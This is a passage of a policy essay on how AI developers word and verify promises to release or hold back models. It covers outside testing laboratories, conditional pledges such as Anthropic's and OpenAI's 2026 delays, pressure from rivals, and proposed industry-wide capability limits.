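With **outside confirmation**, the people who made the promise no longer judge the results. They may still choose a friendly laboratory, restrict what it can examine or change the agent after it has passed. A laboratory that depends on the developer's fees may be reluctant to fail the agent. It is hard to predict how much time a developer would lose in a race, because few organisations can do this work and the right one may not be available when needed. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei would go further and give public agencies or licensed third parties the power to test models and block their training or release. That would reduce the problem of friendly laboratories if the developer couldn't choose its examiner.

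### Promises to release and promises to hold back

These forms all make it easier for a developer to delay a release. The same wording in a promise to hold back a dangerous model could make it easier to release that model. Whether this matters depends on who is harmed when the developer breaks each kind of promise.

If the agent doesn't arrive in March, the bank has trained staff for a system it doesn't have, and a software firm that built a product around the agent loses a few months' sales. Both know who let them down, and they can complain, buy from somebody else and perhaps sue. But if the developer promised to hold back any agent that criminals could hijack, and then released one, criminals might use it to empty a pensioner's bank account. She may never have heard of the developer or its promise, and she would struggle to prove what happened. If the developer had also published the model's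 weights, it couldn't take them back.

The two promises also differ in what the developer needs to keep them. To release the agent in March, it needs a working product, good filters and enough servers. To hold the agent back, it mostly needs to do nothing. In January, before it has any test results, the developer can therefore firmly promise to hold the agent back and be confident that it will be able to do so. It may later become unwilling, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but that is a different problem from being unable.

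Some promises of restraint do require more. A developer that keeps using a model internally needs good security and monitoring, and nobody yet knows how to protect a model's weights from the most capable governments. Withholding a model can also hurt people who would have benefited from it. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release Mythos publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous capabilities, but *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that it gave a preview to selected technology and security companies. Those companies could start looking for flaws in their own software before most criminals had a comparable tool. Amodei later wrote, in a passage quoted by Tech Trenches, that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

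A developer should usually attach conditions to its promises to release a model and make its promises to hold one back as firm as it can. Any exceptions to a promise to hold back should be in the original text. Breaking a promise to release can occasionally do more harm than breaking a promise to hold back, for instance if a hospital has already switched off the old system the new model was going to replace. If the evidence is too unclear to show whether the agent has passed, the developer should wait, because the bank can recover from a delay more easily than the pensioner can recover from an unsafe agent.

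### Do conditions make a promise empty?

A fire insurance policy has value even though it pays out only if there is a fire. It would be worthless if the insurer alone could decide whether there had been a fire, or if it covered only fires that could never happen.

Critics see two faults in Anthropic's conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The delay announced in November doesn't depend on rivals, but Anthropic alone decides when to end it. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus could have serious legal consequences.

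Stein-Perlman suggested that a developer whose pledge depends on rivals should say what would assure it that they were joining in. It might ask for a signed statement from each company and confirmation from evaluators working inside them. Rivals would then know what to offer, and the public could see who had refused.

Even a vague condition may make it easier for a developer to be cautious. When OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August, Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities advanced faster than safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Because OpenAI had said this before, he could present the delay as keeping its word. But the condition was vague enough that he could also have released the model without delay and said that safety was advancing fast enough.

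### Rivals that will not wait

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raising this objection to a pause in AI development in September 2026: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Domestic rivals can also move quickly when a developer holds back. Earlier that year, Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude on safety grounds, and the Defense Department cut its use of the model. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the department's classified networks hours later.

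This objection applies to waiting, but a developer can make a conditional announcement without waiting. Giving a conditional date or a probability may lose it some customers but need not delay the agent.

Twenty working days of outside testing may well delay a release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months. A four-week delay would use up about 8 to 15 per cent of that lead, but nearly a third of a three-month lead over an American rival. A developer considering such a delay therefore has more to fear from an American rival. The Chinese competition that worries Bessent is a weak argument against a month of testing, though a much stronger one against a year's pause.

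American developers could reduce that pressure by agreeing to wait at the same points. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something like this on 30 November (Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026)). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going beyond each agreed level of capability, which amounts to a readiness gate for the whole industry. OpenAI said that pausing work on its most capable models in September had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it didn't know whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

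The proposal doesn't yet solve that problem. Diario TI points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer broke the limit. OpenAI wants to set the levels partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. A rival that stopped at the first level would have to take OpenAI's word that OpenAI had stopped there too.

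In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that even a successful American agreement would be far from enough. He thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If he is right about the time needed, no single company could wait that long, however carefully it worded its promise, and governments would have to make the commitments instead.
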